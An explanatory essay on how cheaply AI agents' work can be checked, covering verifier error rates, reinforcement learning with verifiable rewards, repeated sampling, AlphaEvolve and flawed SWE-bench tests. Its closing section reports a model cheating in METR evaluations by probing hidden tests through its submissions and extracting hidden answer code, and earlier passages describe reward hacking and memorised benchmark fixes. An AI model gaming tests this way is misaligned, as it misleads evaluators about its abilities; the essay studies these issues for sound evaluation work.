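# Verifiability as a limit on autonomous AI agents outside software engineering

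## What it means to check an agent's work

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and accurately someone can check the results of a task. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, code execution and files. Agents are widely thought to do their most reliable unsupervised work in software engineering, where a program can automatically test the code they write. Market analyses and strategy papers have no test suite, and many people in the field think this is why agents lag in such work. Verifiability has therefore become central to the study of agents.

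Most agents run the same simple loop. The model reasons about what to do next, takes an action such as querying a search engine, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. The web-searching agents in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) work this way. A research agent searches and reads sources, then writes a long report with citations; companies sell such systems as "deep research". The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any model-driven system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This includes agents that design and run experiments, so some of the survey's findings concern systems that never write a report for a client.

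### Verifiers and their two errors

A verifier is any procedure that judges whether, or how far, a result is good. Examples include a proof checker, a journal referee and a second language model that grades the result. An automatic verifier runs without a person and does not rely on a model's opinion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifiers in training, groups them by mechanism. Some extract a final answer and compare it with a reference, some execute the response (a program against its unit tests, a proof in a proof checker), and some use a language model as a judge. Only the first two kinds are automatic in the sense used here.

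*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a verifier's false acceptance rate as the share of wrong results it passes, and its false rejection rate as the share of right results it rejects. A user cannot judge from these rates alone how much to trust a result that has passed, because that also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a verifier passes 25% of wrong results and rejects 10% of right ones. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the verifier passes 77 results, of which 5 are wrong. If the agent gets only 20 right, the same verifier passes 38 results, and more than half of them (20) are wrong.

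In training, a false rejection penalises the model for behaviour that deserved a reward, while a false acceptance rewards it for being wrong (*Where the Verifier Fails*, 2026). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* treats false acceptance as the more dangerous error, since a model that makes many attempts can drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly passes. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well with a verifier without doing what the verifier was meant to measure. Verifier errors tend to follow a pattern, which makes them easier for the model to exploit. *Where the Verifier Fails* examined a mathematical answer checker whose tolerance grew in proportion to the number. The checker never accepted an answer that was off by one when the number was below 10,000 and always accepted it from 10,000 upwards, a pattern that an average error rate would have hidden.

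### The asymmetry of verification

The effort of checking work, relative to doing it, varies widely from task to task. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) gave this observation its usual name and best-known examples. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people good would take years.

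The website example shows only that a layperson can check some properties of a site. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not that the site leaks passwords. Zeng and colleagues use this kind of case as their example of a hard check, since code may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it has no security holes can require a full audit or a formal proof. Each property that somebody cares about therefore has its own difficulty of checking, and the easy ones to check are often the visible ones.

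Wei also points out that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. Anyone can mark a competition problem at once if they have an answer key, and nobody has to read code line by line if there is a good set of test cases. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, but they do it once and every later attempt can be checked against them. This helps most when thousands of attempts at the same problem need marking, and much less with a report that one client orders once.

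Wei infers from this asymmetry that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and defines "verifiable" by five properties.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: the verifier can handle many solutions at the same time.
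- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the verifier can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's model case, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size, has all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and scores solutions automatically, has worked on packing problems of this kind. Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples gives a usable substitute.

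Objective truth is the property that better engineering cannot supply. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people disagree about what is good, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. If two annotators give opposite verdicts on the same answer, a verifier that always returns the same verdict on that answer must contradict one of them. The proof rules out only perfect accuracy, so a verifier that matches most readers most of the time could still be very useful.

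Wei's law is better read as a conjecture with a plausible mechanism. His main evidence is that nearly every popular AI benchmark has been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks, and their record shows little about how AI performs on such tasks. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely and therefore needs a way to score them.

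Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached much the same view. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (2025), he called verifiability the feature that best predicts what the new way of making software can do, and described it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something. He says practice requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make a great many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). The last condition overlaps with Wei's list, but resettability adds to it because it concerns the task's surroundings rather than the check. A product launch, for example, is easy to score by its sales figures but nearly impossible to practise, because a company cannot launch the same product on the same untouched market twice.

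### Cheap to check, or good at checking

The asymmetry of verification is the difference in effort between doing a task and checking the result. People often confuse it with the generation-verification gap, which is how much more accurate a particular model is at judging answers than at producing them.

Zeng and colleagues compared how much searching an agent needs to find an answer and to check one on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are very hard to find on the web. In a typical question, the agent must identify a video game released in 1992 that meets several obscure conditions about other games in its series. With the open model GLM-4.5, the agent made about 75 search calls on average to find an answer and 18 to check one, a ratio of roughly four to one. On GAIA, where the questions needed far less searching, the ratio was much smaller, with 17 calls to find an answer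 and 11 to check one.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a good example of checking for accuracy. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would get half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right but almost no scores. A fairer measure is how useful the model's judgments would be for filtering out wrong scores.

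Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers that are right is then *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*). In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract *a* from this share and call the difference verifier gain. The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones (*t* > *f*). With the basketball figures, the verifier would accept 46 answers in 100, of which 40 would be right, so accuracy would rise from 50% to 87%.

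That figure rests on an assumption that probably fails. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, but a model that filters its own work has to catch its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least when they checked themselves, and that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A model that judges other people's errors fairly well may still be poor at judging its own.

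A check that takes little work is still of no use to a model that cannot carry it out accurately. Checking a sudoku solution takes little work, but when Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models of the Qwen-2 family solve four-by-four puzzles and then filter their own solutions, only the largest model benefited. That model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 9% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained almost nothing. These models are old and the figures will have changed, but the principle still holds.

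On trivia questions, the gap in the same experiments was below one point at every size. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either knows a fact or does not, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues used newer models and invented facts that they controlled, and found that models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. A gap therefore opened while exposure to the fact was moderate, and usually closed as exposure grew. The two findings are compatible given the difference in set-up, since Song and colleagues had models check their own answers.

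The term "generation-verification gap" has no settled meaning in this literature. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the gap is positive when a model picks the right answer from several candidates more often than it produces one in a single try, so a large gap is good. This is close to the sense used here. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term for right answers that a model generated but the verifier failed to select, so a large gap is bad.

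### From proof to opinion

Verifiers also differ in how strongly a pass supports a claim. Ding and colleagues rank them in eight tiers by two criteria: soundness, meaning whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true, and resistance to gaming, meaning whether the verifier prevents an agent from passing without doing the work that would justify the claim.

| Tier | Kind of check | Typical use | What a pass leaves open |
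|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the informal claim |
| II | Executable test | Coding agents | Behaviour on inputs that no test covers |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories | Why the result occurred |
| IV | Citation of a source | Research agents | Whether the conclusion follows from the source |
| V | Proxy score or trained verifier | Loops that optimise an internal metric | Whether the score still follows quality |
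| VI | Human expert judgement | Work that people and agents share | Whether the agent misled the expert |
| VII | Agreement between agents, logs | Multi-agent systems | Whether the agents share an error |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language models as graders | Nearly everything |

The ranking puts the human expert two levels below a citation because it measures how independent a check is of the system under test, and an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can fake the text of a published source. This order is debatable for long documents. A citation check establishes only whether the source says what the report claims, while an expert can judge whether the argument holds and whether something important is missing. Ding and colleagues accept part of this point when they call grounding in sources weaker than execution, because a conclusion can be wrong even when its source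 is cited correctly.

A stronger check does not always take more resources. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a trade-off. When the source of judgement is closer to the model being evaluated, the signal comes earlier and takes fewer resources to produce, but it is harder to show that the signal reflects real performance. Rules and formal checks avoid much of this trade-off. They take few resources to run and give the strongest guarantees in the survey, provided the rule accurately represents the task. Many software tasks come close to meeting that condition.

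The ladder ranks checks, but a single piece of work usually needs several. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules telescope observations. Follow-up observations test its decision about where to point, but nothing tests its interpretation of a spectrum. They warn that people tend to trust the unchecked part because the part next to it is well checked. In the same way, accurate quotations and correct arithmetic can make a report's bad recommendation seem credible.

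### Three claims in one

The statement that verifiability holds agents back outside software can mean three things, and each could be true while the others are false.

The claim that verifiability limits AI agents can mean that it limits what developers can train them to do. This is verifier's law, and Karpathy's remark about practice implies it too. The claim would be wrong if skills that models practise on checkable tasks carried over well to uncheckable ones, for example if training a model on mathematics and code also taught it to write sound policy analysis.

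Verifiability can also be read as a limit on what agents can correct while they work. In that case, the agent needs a check it can use during the task, on a problem nobody has solved yet. In competition mathematics, for example, developers have the answer key during training, but the model has none when it meets a new problem. Where an agent can check its work, the benefit may be large. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, Zeng and colleagues raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 36% to 41% by running many more searches and taking a majority vote, which required about 560 extra tool calls. Adding a checking agent instead raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 extra calls. With so few questions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in tool calls is hard to attribute to chance.

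The remaining claim is that verifiability limits what the people who receive the work can safely use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this as a two-part condition: the agent must do the task for less than a worker's wage, and the cost to a human of checking the outcome must stay below a set limit. People don't need to understand how the agent works if they can verify what it produced. The paper gives protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples of easy verification, and thalidomide as a warning. Chemists could synthesise the drug long before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

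Better training alone does not remove this last limit. If an agent writes an excellent strategy paper nine times out of ten, a client who cannot tell which one is bad must either pay an expert to read all ten or risk acting on the bad one.

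## How automatic checks improve training and search

A verifier can improve an agent in three ways. Developers can use it to train the underlying model, and the agent can use it to choose among several attempts at a task or to fix mistakes before later work builds on them. Short calculations for each use show how much the improvement depends on how accurate the check is and when the agent can use it.

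### Training on checked attempts

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences scores each attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, kept that procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, and named the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other researchers had already done this for mathematics alone. The best-known early demonstration was R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from such rewards, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By September 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* called the method a leading way to improve already trained models on mathematics and code.

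Developers first collect tasks that come with known answers or tests. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Sample: the model makes several attempts at the same task. DeepSeek took 16 attempts at each question and 32 questions per training step.
2. Score: an automatic verifier, such as an answer checker or a set of tests, marks every attempt.
3. Compare: the training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others in its group. This number is the attempt's advantage.
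4. Update: the program adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable.

DeepSeek's version of the comparison is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. If *r* is the score of one attempt, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

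If two of eight attempts pass (score 1) and six fail (score 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. These figures use the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts when computing the standard deviation. The other common convention divides by one less than that number, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

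The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If only one attempt in eight passes, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. GRPO in its standard form gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If an attempt reaches the right answer through nine good steps and one bad one, training therefore reinforces the bad step too, and only a large number of attempts can average this out.

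When all attempts at a task get the same score, the formula gives each one an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such sets of attempts silent groups and finds them mostly among very easy and very hard tasks. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups. At a success rate of 25%, only 10% of groups are silent, and at 50% fewer than 1% are. A verifier is therefore most useful for training on tasks that the model can sometimes do.

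*DAPO* (2025) introduced a common remedy, which is to discard any task on which all attempts pass or all fail and keep sampling to replace it. This takes more computing. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to rate image quality, about 16% of the groups of attempts gave no training signal. Replacing them required 87% more attempts and made each round of training about 40% longer.

Without a verifier, the training program has no score to put into the formula. Developers can ask a model judge for a mark instead, but if it gives all eight drafts of a strategy paper seven out of ten, the group provides no training signal. If the judge gives seven drafts 7.0 and one draft 7.1, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the odd draft gets +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed a test. When the extra tenth of a point is random, the effects roughly cancel out over many groups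 and training wastes effort, but when it comes from a bias, such as a preference for longer drafts, the effects add up.

Some developers leave out the division. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where they trained a model to write fiction using rewards from a judge that applied a list of criteria. A small difference in score then produces a small update to the model, though a biased judge still moves the model in the wrong direction.

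DeepSeek trained its models for far longer with fixed rules than with learned preference rewards. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps against fixed rules, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek therefore added reward models for general tasks, one of which it trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The two runs had different aims, so their step counts are only loosely comparable.

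### Trying again until something passes

A verifier can also help a model after training. Suppose an agent gets a task right 20% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A verifier that passes every right answer and no wrong one therefore raises the success rate from 20% to 89% by selecting a correct attempt whenever there is one, without making the agent any better at the task.

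If 20% of attempts are right, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 100 attempts produce 18 right answers that pass and 8 wrong ones that pass. An accepted answer is therefore right 69% of the time (18 out of 26). More attempts do not change this percentage, because right and wrong answers keep passing at the same rates.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random. With *a*, *t* and *f* as in the earlier formula (the agent's accuracy and the shares of right and wrong answers that pass), the share of all attempts that pass is *s* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*, and the chance of submitting a right answer after *N* attempts is

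(*at* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, but the product cannot exceed the first factor.

| Attempts | Right answer, perfect verifier | Right answer, imperfect verifier | Wrong answer, imperfect verifier | Nothing passes, imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% |
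| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | under 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 31% | almost never |

With a single attempt, the imperfect verifier lowers the success rate from 20% to 18%, because it rejects some right answers and the agent has nothing else to submit. Iyengar found the same effect in data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. Filtering single attempts through a model that judged the patches lowered the share of faults solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. These rates treat a missing answer as no better than a wrong one, but a client who would act on a wrong answer may prefer to get none.

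Lowering false acceptance raises the ceiling far more than lowering false rejection. In the example, reducing the share of wrong answers the verifier passes from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 69% to 96%. Keeping that share at 10% but passing every right answer would raise it only to 71%. With the original verifier, the ceiling is 90% for an agent that is right half the time, but only 16% for one that is right 2% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore help weak agents least, unless the verifier almost never passes a wrong answer.

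*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming tasks. It used the unit tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to judge whether solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set than those from stronger models. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. The paper also included a penalty for false passes, since faulty code that looks finished can do harm. When that penalty was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing.

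In Iyengar's later work on the same benchmark, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This only seems to contradict the earlier result, which measured something different. A strong model's mistakes are harder for a fixed set of tests to detect, but it makes far fewer of them, so most of its passing solutions are still right. Because the false acceptance rate depends on both the verifier and the agent, developers have to measure it again when the agent improves.

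### When attempts are not independent

The 89% figure assumes that each attempt has a 20% chance of success regardless of the others. Real tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves one task in five and never solves the rest also has a 20% success rate, but giving it ten attempts per task would not raise that rate. Real agents fall between these two cases. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

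Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of combining them. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, but would have added 5 if their failures were independent. Similarly, all 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed to resolve the same 26 of its 500 faults.

When tasks vary in difficulty, an answer that passes only after several failed attempts is also more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy (the agent is right 87% of the time) and 42% are hard (it is right 13% of the time). The verifier passes every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones. An answer that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for a first pass on the second attempt and 42% on the third.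 Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most passes are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematical training data, where passing answers were more often wrong when the model had needed more attempts to get one. Developers who train on rare successes found after many attempts may therefore be rewarding mistakes.

Asking several verifiers, or asking one verifier several times, helps only if their errors differ. Iyengar tested eight model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and at least six of them accepted a third of all the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of relying on one increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, so it brought almost no benefit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine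 calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, they also raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

Developers can also combine different kinds of verifier into one score and submit the answer that scores highest. *Weaver*, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, does this, and it narrowed the gap between what a model can generate and what it selects by 14.5% on average. When Iyengar applied Weaver's scores to MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge call. How often the very highest scores go to right answers limits how accurate this kind of selection can be, and developers can measure that only with a sample of answers whose correctness they have established another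 way.

### AlphaEvolve: search against a score

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, builds on its best earlier attempts, whereas the methods described so far start each attempt from scratch. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system puts earlier programs from a database into prompts, and language models propose changes. It runs and scores the changed programs, then adds the best correct ones to the database for the next round. It also keeps some variety among the stored programs so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

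The language models' weights stay the same throughout, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. Improvements accumulate in the database of programs instead. For mathematical problems, these programs are often search procedures themselves. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model mostly designed search procedures, which ordinary computers then ran many times at low cost.

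Matrix multiplication shows what the method can do with a good evaluator. The aim is to multiply two grids of numbers using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. A program can check exactly whether a proposed algorithm is correct and count its multiplications, so the rate of false acceptance is close to zero. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found an algorithm that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Google has also applied the system to practical problems such as scheduling work in data centres.

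Each round of search starts from the winners of the last, so the ceiling for independent attempts does not apply. A graded score lets small improvements accumulate even when a single attempt would be very unlikely to produce a complete solution. Accumulation also makes a flawed score more dangerous, because the search will keep whatever exploits the flaw. *CVEvolve* (2026), which concerns programs that process scientific data, warns that this kind of search can fit the development data too closely unless developers keep separate data for a final test. Wei sees no harm in fitting one problem closely when solving that problem is the whole aim. These views are compatible because the score in a packing problem is what people want, whereas in data processing it only estimates how a program will do on data that nobody has collected yet.

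Writing the evaluator can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. Newer designs give the agent more control over the search but still use an external score. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the agent runs the search itself instead of proposing candidates inside a fixed loop, and a verifier scores the results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that such methods work only where evaluators exist, and notes that clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are clear and easy to apply. To use AlphaEvolve on a strategy paper, someone would have to write code that scores the paper in a way worth optimising for.

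### Repairing errors before they spread

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each of a task's 100 steps has a 1% chance of error and any error spoils the result, the agent succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

A check during the work is far more useful than an equally accurate check at the end. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each step has a 1% chance of error, and the check is perfect. If the agent can check only the finished work, fewer than 1% of runs pass, and it needs on average about 152 complete runs, or 76,000 steps, to get one that passes. If it can check each step and repeat those that fail, it needs about 505 steps on average.

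After detecting an error, the agent has to repair it without damaging anything else. In the 100-step task, a check might catch and repair 90% of errors but also raise a false alarm on 1% of correct steps. If the agent responds to each false alarm by replacing a correct step with a wrong one, the error rate per step rises to 1.09% and the success rate falls to 33%, slightly worse than with no check. False alarms are therefore more harmful here than in repeated sampling, where they lead only to an extra attempt.

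These calculations assume that errors occur independently at each step, which is rarely true. Errors may cluster in certain tasks. If an agent makes no errors on four tasks in five and has a 5% error rate per step on the fifth, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 80% of tasks instead of 37%. An agent may also recover from a mistake by itself, or make one that does not affect the result. In all these cases the formula gives too low a completion rate, so an agent's average error rate is not enough to predict how often it will finish a long task.

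The assumption of independence is more often too optimistic for the check. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99% and raise success on the 100-step task to 99%. But if both miss the same kind of error, the second adds nothing and success stays at 90%. The overlap among Iyengar's judges on MATH-500 suggests that models that check each other's work can easily miss the same kinds of error.

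A compiler or a test can report a coding agent's mistake minutes after the agent makes it. An agent writing a market analysis may define the market incorrectly in the third of 100 steps and get no error message. It can then carry out the remaining 97 steps correctly and still deliver a wrong forecast.

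## How reliable the automatic checks are in software

Software is well suited to automatic checking, but code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A specification describes what the code should do on all inputs, and is often just a few sentences from a user who reported a fault. Even when code meets its specification, the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the shared code, can refuse to merge it because it is hard to read or modify, or because it ignores the project's conventions.

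### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real software faults, uses tests instead of a specification. Each problem pairs a fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that fixed it. The agent sees the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes a set of failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. The benchmark judges every possible fix with these tests, many of which the original programmers wrote to check one particular fix.

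OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair problems remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had picked these 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover the 362 problems outside the sample.

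In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three reported faults, but the benchmark describes only one of them. Models often repaired that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

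A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, which concerns the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems.

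OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while separate panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an independent audit of the whole set found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. This range is probably lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

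The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that last group, because the tests covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models' scores also suggest that a pass on this benchmark can mean little. In eight months, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have passed them by submitting an incomplete fix, guessing an unstated requirement correctly, or remembering the original code.

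### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of the 15 ready to merge.

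None of the four passing changes included adequate tests, three had missing or poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a developer. The sample is very small, the estimates are rough, and the model is now old.

The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and used real maintainers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. They decided whether to merge each change or ask for more work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

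The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' decisions than under the tests.

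Maintainers refused some changes over style or project standards, but they found that others did not fix the reported fault or broke something else. In those cases, the tests had passed faulty code. Maintainers also refused a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so whether a change is fit to merge seems to be partly a matter of taste.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when it included only models that were the best available at their release.

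The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one problem. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, which took problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a working solution. METR had maintainers judge whether they would accept particular failed changes, and a change that fails an unfair test may also have real faults.

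### When the agent attacks the test

The flaws described so far can mislead people even when an agent is honestly trying to solve the problem. An agent can also look for weaknesses in the test, which is called reward hacking. METR (2026) ran into this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

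METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Hiding the tests was therefore not enough to protect them.

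The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

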